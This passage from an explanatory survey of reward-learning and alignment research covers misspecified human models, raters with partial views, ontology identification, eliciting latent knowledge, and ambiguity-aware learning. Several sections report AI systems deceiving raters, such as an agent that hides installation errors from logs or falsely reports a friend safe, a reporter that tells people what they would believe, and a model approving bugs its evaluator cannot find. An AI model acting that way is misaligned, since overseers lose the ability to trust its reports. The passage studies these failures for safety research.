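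Hong and colleagues also showed that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small divergence. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, their upper limit on the divergence is 50, which is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing about the inferred reward. But the limit shrinks to zero as the error shrinks, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate.

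The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which rules out pairs like Ada and Bea. They also assume log-concavity, but they found a simple navigation problem where it fails. They compare reward functions by the distance between the numbers in θ, and Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

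Their experiments supported the optimistic view, because small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward in every case. In three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer, less valuable one, and 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner inferred the landing pad's location from the actions of players who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

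The researchers then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players and treated its play as the true human behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this program, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

This is encouraging, but the tests were easy. The learner had to infer only a single number each time, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the cancelling rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs could not arise. The human model also improved by moving straight towards the right answer, whereas a real researcher might correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it.

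Larger errors are clearly harmful. *Human irrationality* compared learners that knew a person's bias with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality, using random decision problems and a driving simulation. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than changing which bias the person had. In the paper's grid example, a short-sighted person takes the nearby reward because she can't see the better one further away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

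### Misjudging what the person could have chosen

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error, in which the robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from.

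One experiment simulated a person who demonstrated routes across four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. She always gave the best demonstration available to her, but the robot assumed she had a different set of options. For each kind of mistake, the experiment ran 24 cases and compared this robot with one that knew her real options. Regret is the difference in true reward between the two robots.

| Could she give the best demonstration? | Robot's mistake about her options | Mean regret |
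|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often behaved just as well as if it had known the person's options. The high average in the last row came from a few cases of very high regret, up to 24.7. In one example, the person had only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot left out the other route and wrongly assumed she could have taken several shorter, safer ones. Because she seemed to have rejected these, it inferred that she preferred lava and longer routes, the opposite of the truth.

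A negative regret means that the mistake helped. Freedman and colleagues' robot could benefit in this way by luck, because it saw only one demonstration. The summary of Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper states that a learner can never gain from misspecification, but that statement is about guarantees with unlimited data. Freedman and colleagues also proved that harm and benefit cancel out on average if the robot's and the person's sets of options are as likely to be swapped as not, and the person would give the same demonstration from either set.

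Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But in their peanuts example, the robot goes wrong because its set of options includes a packet that the shopper never noticed. In a fifth grid, which tested a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly inferred that she had rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, and its regret was 0.666.

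### Raters who see only part of the outcome

People who compare a machine's outputs can be mistaken about what they are judging. Soares worried about this in the case of a system that abandons the operator's friend, spends the savings on the operator and reports that the friend is safe.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this worry into a theorem about learning from human comparisons. In their model, the machine sees the whole state of the world, while the rater sees only some observations. From these she forms a belief B about what happened, and she compares outcomes by the value she expects. Ordinary training treats her as if she had seen everything, so with enough data it gives an outcome s the score

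G_obs(s) = [sum over every possible outcome s′ of B(s′ | what she saw) × G(s′)]

where G is the true value of an outcome. The policy learns to produce whatever looks best to her.

Suppose the operator values the friend's safety at 10, the friend's abandonment at −10, and the extra comforts at 1. Taking the friend to safety is then worth 10, and the betrayal is worth −9. If she believes the report, she scores the betrayal at 11, so training favours it. If she suspects with probability p that a report accompanied by new comforts is false, she scores the betrayal at 11 − 20p. Training favours the honest option only if p is above 5 per cent.

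Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways the result can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the truly best one and makes the rater overestimate outcomes by more. In overjustification, a policy reduces her underestimates but is worse than the best one, because impressing her makes the actual outcomes worse. They proved that if the same outcome always looks the same to the rater, any policy that training favors over the truly best one must do at least one of these things.

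The proof follows from a simple piece of accounting:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the trained policy, which requires a bigger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than for the best policy. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

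In one example, an agent installs software and a human rater reads the log. The agent can hide error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a program, the rater may think the agent never tried to install it, when in fact the installation failed. If she rarely suspects a hidden error, training teaches the agent to hide errors. Suspicion can also cause problems. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a sceptical rater assumes the agent skipped it, so the agent learns to print long logs that she doesn't want to read. In simulated training, the agent switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

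This is the clearest case of an early MIRI worry that still applies to current methods. The machine in the theorem maximises a score based on incomplete information, and it need not intend to deceive anyone. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and it assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that maximises the learned score perfectly. It also leaves out systems that describe their own results to the rater, so Soares's example fits only if we treat the false report as part of the world, like an entry in a log. But Lang and colleagues cite two experimental papers from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged when raters had partial information or too little time.

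One remedy is to include the rater's beliefs in the human model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It produced the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. The fourth failed because even a correct model of the rater's beliefs can leave the reward function ambiguous. If a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, her choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, and a reward function that greatly overvalues suppressing errors can fit those choices.

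When there is no such ambiguity, they proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. This result is more forgiving than Skalse and Abate's, but it still requires a good estimate of what each rater believes. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only raters' expectations of the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* developed this approach further in 2025.

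Developers could also combine many quick ratings based on partial views with a few slower ones based on a full investigation, which in Soares's example would mean sometimes sending someone to check on the friend. A machine could act cautiously when several reward functions fit the ratings. Or the rater could ask the machine what information it has about the outcome, which would avoid having to model her beliefs. In 2024 nobody knew how to ensure the answers were truthful, and someone would also have to translate them from the machine's model of the world into terms she understands.

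## Ontology identification and the features of a learned reward

Ontology identification is MIRI's name for the problem of translating between a machine's model of the world and a person's. Soares explained it with the goal of making diamond, which is far simpler than anything people value. In his example, programmers who think of the world as made of atoms label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms in it that are bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also inspect the machine's model of the world and write a tool that finds the atoms in it, so that the machine can rate outcomes it hasn't seen before.

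Then the machine learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but has no entry for atoms. The tool finds no carbon, so the machine rates every outcome in the new model at zero, however much diamond it contains. Even if the machine is 99.9 per cent sure of the new physics, it chooses all its actions for the 0.1 per cent chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere, because only in that case can its actions change the rating.

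Anyone who knows the physics can see that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by a carbon atom. The machine needs a general method for working this out, even when its model changes in ways nobody foresaw. Soares suggested that it could go back to its training data whenever its model improved and infer again what the programmers had labelled. Soares thought this was promising but far from being formalized.

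### De Blanc's map between two models

Peter de Blanc had already tried to write it down, at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that assigns a value U to each state in its old model and then adopts a new model. A map M links the two by giving, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average of the old values:

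U_new(s) = [sum over old states o of M(o | s) × U(o)]

The difficulty is choosing M. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on how the two models behave, and not on what anyone had named their states. Let Tˣ contain a model's probabilities of moving between states after action x, and let A contain its probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. With a second map N from old states to new ones, the aim is that

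T₁ˣ ≈ N T₀ˣ M and A₁ ≈ A₀M

If we translate a new state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives. The same should hold in the other direction. De Blanc's program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error, measured by KL divergence.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the map the program found. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

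| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

These are sensible answers, but de Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and the search is impractical for large models. Even for the corridor, the program produced several different solutions, and the map above is the best of ten runs.

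*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more basic problem. Suppose a thief has taken a diamond and rigged the camera to keep showing it. De Blanc's method looks for the old state that predicts the same readings. The best match is the one in which the diamond is still there, so the agent would put a high value on an empty room.

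Soares hoped that multi-level world-models would make the translation easier, since people seldom think about everyday things as collections of atoms. If a machine's model had a level that included diamonds, the label could keep referring to them there even if the model's underlying physics changed.

### Reward as a weighted sum of known features

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly started with features that the learner could already compute. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, someone had written the code that computed each feature, so the learner only had to find the weights. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the first formal version of an assistance game, makes a similar assumption. The human and the robot share one set of states and one formula for the reward, and the robot lacks only the formula's parameters.

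Many robotics researchers still work this way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) represents the reward as a weighted sum of candidate features, which may come from an engineer, training or a language model.

The assumption fails when a person cares about something that isn't among the features. Suppose a robot carries coffee along a table while Ada sits at one side. It can take the near, middle or far lane, and her laptop is in the middle one. The robot measures two features of each route, its length and its distance from Ada, both in decimetres, and picks the route with the lowest weighted sum of the two. At first the weight on length is 1 and the weight on distance from Ada is 0, so the robot takes the shortest route, which passes over the laptop. Ada pushes the robot's arm into the far lane.

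Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the usual rule for learning from such a push:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the corrected route − features of the planned route)

The corrected route is 1 decimetre longer and 3 decimetres further from Ada. With α = 0.2, the weight on length falls from 1 to 0.8, and the weight on distance from Ada from 0 to −0.6. The negative weight makes distance from Ada a benefit, so the robot has learned that Ada likes her coffee kept away from her.

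| Lane | Length | Distance from Ada | Cost before the push | Cost after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 11 | 2 | 11 | 7.6 |
| Middle | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Far | 11 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

The robot now takes the far lane, which seems to work until Ada moves her laptop there and the robot carries the coffee over it. She pushes the arm back to the middle, which exactly reverses the earlier update and returns the weights to 1 and 0. When the laptop goes back to the middle, the robot carries the coffee over it again.

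More corrections won't help. Both features have the same values whether or not there is a laptop in the lane, so no choice of weights can make the robot avoid it. Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't help either, because it only lets the robot compare hypotheses that are all wrong.

### Noticing that something is missing

Bobu and colleagues wanted a robot to notice when none of its hypotheses explains what a person is doing. Researchers usually fix β, the number in the Boltzmann rule that measures how reliably someone picks the better option, in advance, but this robot estimates it along with the weights. β is high for a set of weights that makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal. If her behaviour looks random under every set, β is low for all of them, which suggests that she cares about something the robot has no feature for.

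They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from a laptop. When the instruction was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β on the correct weights. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

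But the method could fail if the person started in a different position. In that case, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.

When someone pushes the arm while it is moving, the robot has to estimate β quickly. For this, Bobu and colleagues used

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the dimension of the push, and λ is how much people mind the effort. If someone shoves the arm sideways when a light press downwards would have brought it just as close to the table, they probably weren't trying to change its distance from the table. The robot then scales the change in its weights by the probability that its features explain the push.

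In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm on four tasks, two of which involved a feature the robot lacked. On those two, the robot that estimated β came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned equally from every push, but the difference was not significant on the others. People also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at the task or at understanding them. This makes sense, since a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still doesn't do what the person wants.

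Ada's push would probably pass this check. Pushing the cup straight away from herself is the most efficient way to increase its distance from her, so the robot's features seem to explain the push perfectly.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that notices it is missing a feature can ask a person to teach it. In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person teaches a robot about her laptop by holding the arm above it and then moving the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. The missing feature is high at the start of this movement, called a feature trace, and low at the end. Any two points on the trace can therefore be compared, and the earlier one should have the higher value. A trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the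 Bradley–Terry formula. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original push to work out the feature's weight.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with a network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. That network received the known features and the raw positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it, so in principle it could have learned the missing feature. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried.

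They then had 12 people give ten traces for each feature in a simulator. Rewards built on these traces still beat the network, even though the network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. This is good evidence that explicit teaching needs less data, at least for features about distance. But all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them what to teach. Someone who only knows that the robot makes her uncomfortable might not know what movement to show it.

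*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person teaches the features one at a time, then shows the robot how to combine them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, because the variation may mean that nobody has shown it what to do about them. The robot then describes the gap in words and asks for a demonstration that covers it.

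People often find it easier to say what is missing from a robot's features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of someone telling a robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the laptop to the robot's features, widens the new feature to cover other electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In seven simulated navigation tests, scored from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best, the system averaged between 0.91 and 1. A method that could only add features scored 1 when the feature list needed only additions, but 0.69 when it needed all three kinds of edit.

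Twelve people also tried the system on simulated household tasks and rated it significantly better at understanding what they meant than methods that could only add or only remove features. However, it relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual ones. It also doesn't use what a correction implies about how much a feature matters, as when someone says to stay even further from the laptop, and the robot still has to learn the weights from demonstrations.

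### When a network finds the features

A reward model for a language system turns a text into a long list of internal numbers and usually computes the score as a weighted sum of them. These numbers are the reward's features. Training finds them along with the weights instead of starting from a given list, and nobody knows in advance what each one stands for.

This removes part of the problem, because nobody has to foresee that laptops matter, and a network that has read a great deal of text probably represents laptops somewhere already. But the score may depend on something that only correlated with people's choices in the training data, such as the length of an answer. Mistakes can also be harder to notice. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out that the more hypotheses a learner can express, the more likely one of them is to fit any particular input, even if all of them are wrong. Only a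 lot more varied input would reveal the error.

People disagreed about whether ontology identification was worth studying by itself. In discussions with MIRI researchers, Christiano argued that the harder problem was goal inference, which means using everything a person would do to work out what she wants. Someone who believes outdated physics makes mistakes as a result, and he argued that a method that could handle human mistakes in general would handle those too. In his view, a method for translating between models would reveal little about what anyone wants.

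The MIRI side largely accepted this but saw two reasons to continue. A machine that does concrete physical tasks needs the translation even if it never has to infer anyone's values, and nobody had a promising approach to goal inference. Christiano replied that goal inference might not be a well-defined problem, in which case researchers should avoid any plan that depended on solving it. The alternatives he knew of relied on human behaviour throughout, so they also avoided ontology identification.

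Christiano also doubted that multi-level models would be enough, because much of what people know doesn't look like a set of facts about the world at any level of detail. The MIRI side had a broader kind of model in mind, in which high-level facts need not follow from lower-level ones. They thought a small group might develop useful models for something like the diamond maker within a few years.

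The diamond maker is a good argument for MIRI's position. Its designers know exactly what they want, so there is no goal to infer, and the machine still fails. Christiano's argument is stronger for value loading, because a perfect translation would still not tell us which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes.

### Asking the machine what it knows

In 2021 Christiano made ontology identification central to ARC's research. He and his colleagues credit MIRI with recognising its importance long before they did. They restated it as a problem about training neural networks and narrowed it to plain questions with clear answers, such as whether a diamond is still in a room.

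In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake looks as good as one that protects it. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the swap. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the machine to report such information when people can't see it for themselves.

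The obvious method is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computations and answer questions about them. People supply the correct answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's representation of the vault, for example by checking every point in space for a diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

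| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves no visible sign | It is gone | It is there |

Training includes only cases like the first two rows, so both reporters score perfectly. If the people giving the answers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher, because it makes the same mistake.

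Christiano and colleagues proposed training methods that might favour the direct translator, then tried to imagine cases in which each could fail. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers and then says what really happened. This would rule out a reporter that copies a typical viewer, but not one that reasons as well as the best human could. In another, other AI systems teach people more about the world so that they can label harder cases. But the model that predicts best might have no place for familiar ideas like "diamond", and people who adopted it would face the same problem as Soares's machine.

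Training could also favour simpler reporters. Simulating a person requires a full model of how she thinks, whereas translation needs only a rule for each concept, so this should work while the predictor is small. But as the predictor grows, the rules may become longer while the model of the person stays the same size, until the human simulator is the simpler of the two. Penalising reporters for the computation they use looked more promising, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation. ARC found a possible counterexample to this too, but couldn't rule out that carefully designed training questions would get around it.

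These arguments show that each method could fail, but not how likely that is. ARC looked for a method that would work in the worst case, and it didn't claim to know which reporter ordinary training would find. For practical use, it suggested training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022. The problem is still open, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) defined it precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one to which the machine assigns the highest probability, and truthful if it is correct. They prove that the two coincide for a capable enough machine with enough information. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable way to encourage honesty, except on questions whose answers nobody can check.

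They give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is correct, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and so approve code with a bug too subtle for her to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is always possible when the evaluator is right throughout training but would be wrong somewhere else, and the training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable models. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that performs as well as possible in training and elsewhere is dishonest.

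The result for perfect evaluators is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training may produce a dishonest machine, not that it will or probably will, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the machine to choose between candidates. The paper also assumes that the machine and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the diamond maker's difficulty. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question referred to something that matches nothing in the machine's model.

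*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence how the model generalises. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality, and in use it responds as it would to an ideal one. This might work if the model correctly extends the pattern from weak evaluators to strong ones. But no ideal evaluator supplied training data, so the model could instead learn what would satisfy a very careful human.

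Looking inside the network may be a way around this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work from 2022 that found, without using labels, directions in language models' internal activity that correspond to whether a statement is true. Friedl and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Adam Karvonen and others trained language models to explain such activity in words. If a single internal number tracked whether the diamond was in the room, people could read it. They would still have to make sure that the number didn't track whether a person would think the diamond was there, and Christiano and colleagues suggest doing this by checking how the number relates to the rest of the network. They expect the hardest cases to be those in which no short formula connects the network's numbers to anything people have a word for.

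## Detecting what the training data leave undecided

Even when a network represents everything people care about, its training data can't determine which of those things a label refers to if they always appeared together. MIRI illustrated this with the parable of the tank detector. An army photographs empty woods one day and woods with hidden tanks the next, and researchers train a program to sort the two sets. It does extremely well, even on photographs held back for testing, but it fails on new ones. The first day was sunny and the second was cloudy, so the program had learned to distinguish bright pictures from dark ones.

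The tank story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992 and suggests that it began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. Taylor and colleagues report a similar case, which they heard first-hand from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory trained a program to classify bugs on microscope slides, but the program learned to go by the size of the bubbles in the slides, because the laboratory had prepared each type of bug on a different day.

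More photographs from the same two days would not have helped. Taylor and colleagues wanted a program that would detect that its training data included no tanks in sunshine and no empty woods under cloud, and would ask the operator about those cases. They called this inductive ambiguity identification. The program should ask only when necessary, since one that asks about everything is safe but useless. Its questions should also help determine whether the labels depend on tanks or on brightness. A program that already classifies by brightness might ask about pictures of medium brightness, but the answers would only teach it how dark a picture has to be to count as a tank picture.

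### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

MIRI's main technical candidate in 2016 was "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) had developed it in *Knows What It Knows* for machines whose actions affect what data they see. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "don't know", and is then told the correct label. A single wrong answer fails the whole run, and the number of don't-knows must stay below a limit fixed in advance.

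The simplest method keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. If the hypotheses all agree about a new case, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know", receives the label and deletes every hypothesis that got the case wrong.

Suppose the learner in the parable considers four rules for saying "yes": the picture contains a tank, the picture is dark, both are true, or at least one is true. All four rules fit every training photograph. The table shows what happens when new photographs arrive, and a dash marks a rule the learner has already deleted.

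| New photograph | Tank | Dark | Both | At least one | Learner's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tank, sunny | Yes | No | No | Yes | Don't know (label: yes) |
| No tank, sunny | No | – | – | No | No |
| No tank, cloudy | No | – | – | Yes | Don't know (label: no) |
| Tank, sunny | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |

After two queries, only the correct rule is left, and the learner never has to ask again. In general, each don't-know deletes at least one hypothesis but never the correct one, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses asks at most |H| − 1 times. For the tanks that limit is three, but two queries were enough because the first deleted two rules.

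The limit on how often a learner says "I don't know" can be far smaller than the number of possible cases. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one regular starts fights and another always prevents them. With ten regulars, 1,024 different groups could be in the bar, but there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The owner can therefore learn to predict every fight while saying "I don't know" at most 89 times.

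### The limits of the guarantee

Taylor and colleagues named two obstacles to using KWIK learning in highly capable systems. One is realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Suppose the army wants to find only enemy tanks, and every tank in the training photographs was an enemy tank. All four rules are now wrong. The learner asks about a friendly tank in sunshine, receives the label "no", and deletes "tank" and "at least one". The two remaining rules both require a dark picture. When an enemy tank appears in sunshine, both rules give "no", so the learner answers "no" without asking. Because it gets labels only when it asks, it never receives the label that would correct the error.

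A 2011 variant by Szita and Szepesvári can handle some cases where no hypothesis is correct. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the hypotheses are simple weighted sums.

The other obstacle is that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. The four rules about tanks are all the rules that use the two yes-or-no features and fit the training data. Two features allow four kinds of photograph. Training covered two of them, so the learner had to ask about the other two. If we add wind as a third feature, and the army took all its training photographs on calm days, there are eight kinds and the learner may have to ask about six. With twenty features, it may need more than a million queries.

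This is close to what Soares feared when he imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns. A KWIK learner treats every disagreement among its hypotheses alike, so information about which ambiguities people care about has to come from another source.

Restricting the form of the rules helps in some cases. If the answer is an exact weighted sum of d features, d labels are enough, because the learner can work out any further case as a combination of those it has seen. But even rules of the form "all of these features must be present" can require the learner to answer "don't know" exponentially many times. Noisy labels increase the number of labels needed. Li, Littman and Walsh's formula gives about 1,060 labels for learning a single probability to within 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence.

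The learner could ask much less if it were allowed a few mistakes. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, describes a method that lets the hypotheses vote and answers with the majority if the minority is small enough. If the learner may make k mistakes, and sees the correct label after every case, the number of don't-knows is at most

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1))

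With a million hypotheses and no mistakes allowed, the learner may answer "I don't know" up to 999,999 times. Allowing one mistake reduces that limit to 2,000, and allowing two reduces it to 300. This tradeoff would work well for sorting photographs, but MIRI wanted guarantees that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes, because a single one might be catastrophic.

### Other attempts at a guarantee

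Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each case instead of one. A set containing both "tank" and "no tank" marks the case as ambiguous, and the method can ensure that the true label is in the set about 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. That condition fails in the parable, since sunny tanks appear only after training. It would also fail if an enemy learned about the detector and disguised its tanks. Even where the condition holds, Taylor and colleagues object that the method permits errors in 5 per cent of cases, and those could be the important ones.

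Jessica Taylor also tried to weaken the realizability assumption. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, describes a system whose prior Q over labelling rules differs from an unknown "true" prior P. The system should do almost as well on average as if it had known P. To make this possible, Taylor assumed that Q contains a "grain of truth":

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every labelling rule f

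If k is 100, the system must assign a probability of at least 0.5 per cent to a rule whose true probability is 50 per cent. The system's prior can therefore be badly wrong, but it must still include every rule that might be correct. MIRI had promising early results for some classification tasks and described the work as unfinished.

*Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, a follow-up post based on Taylor's idea, shows what such an assumption can achieve. Its learner repeatedly chooses an action and decides whether to check it for catastrophic risk before taking it. The learner already has estimates of how often each action needs checking, which are never too low and, overall, not much too high. At least one action is always safe. Under these assumptions, both the number of checks and the regret over T steps grow in proportion to T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that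 is about 100,000 checks in a million steps.

The post concedes that a self-driving car can't always stay safe by doing nothing, and that the estimates would be very difficult to obtain. The second problem seems more serious to me for ambiguity identification, because a learner that can estimate well where it needs to check already has much of the information the method was supposed to provide.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved a stronger guarantee for a machine that can ask a mentor what to do. They first showed that, in the worst case, a machine either keeps asking at a constant rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, and what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones, then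 the machine's extra risk of ever causing a catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero over time. The share of steps on which it asks also approaches zero.

Unlike the basic KWIK method, this one works with infinitely many possible policies. But it still requires a known class of policies that contains the mentor's, and it assumes that the mentor's choices depend only on things the machine can also observe. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider the harder case of a machine that has no mentor and can only carry out an existing policy or abstain.

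### A written reward as evidence

Reward functions that engineers write by hand leave cases undecided too. An engineer chooses rewards that work in the environments she has in mind, and they may be no guide to what she wants elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what she wanted in those environments. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring her true reward function from the one she wrote.

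In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects grass and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only those. The robot then comes across lava. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

The inference needs a model of how engineers write rewards. Let w* be the true weights on the features of a route, w̃ the weights she wrote, and M the environment she had in mind. Then

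P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

where ξ is a route that a robot following w̃ would take in M, and φ(ξ) counts the features along it. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with whole reward functions as the options. The better a written reward makes the robot behave in M, judged by what she really wants, the likelier she is to write it. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

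Here φ̃ is the average feature count under the written reward, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. There is no lava in M, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight on lava therefore drops out of the calculation, and the robot learns nothing about it beyond its prior, whether she wrote a zero for lava deliberately or left it there by default.

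Suppose each square of dirt is worth −1. The direct route to the target crosses four squares of dirt and four of lava, and the detour crosses twelve squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth 10, 0 or −10.

| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Way around |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | −12 |
| 0 | −4 | −12 |
| −10 | −44 | −12 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −12 |
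| Worst of the three | −44 | −12 |

A robot that maximises the average drives over the lava. Ramachandran and Amir's result recommends exactly this to a machine that can't learn anything more, and the trouble is that the prior makes a pleasant surprise as likely as a nasty one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the route that does best in the worst case:

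chosen route = the ξ that maximises [min over sampled w of w · φ(ξ)]

This robot goes around.

The route that worst-case planning chooses depends on where we put zero. If we measured both routes relative to the direct one, the direct route would be worth 0 in every row, and the way around would be worth −48, −8 and 32. The cautious robot would then take the direct route through the lava, because its worst case is 0 rather than −48. The researchers tried several reference points. Comparing each route with the robot's average behaviour in the training environment worked best, perhaps because the test environments were so similar to the training one. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route.

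### The Lavaland experiments

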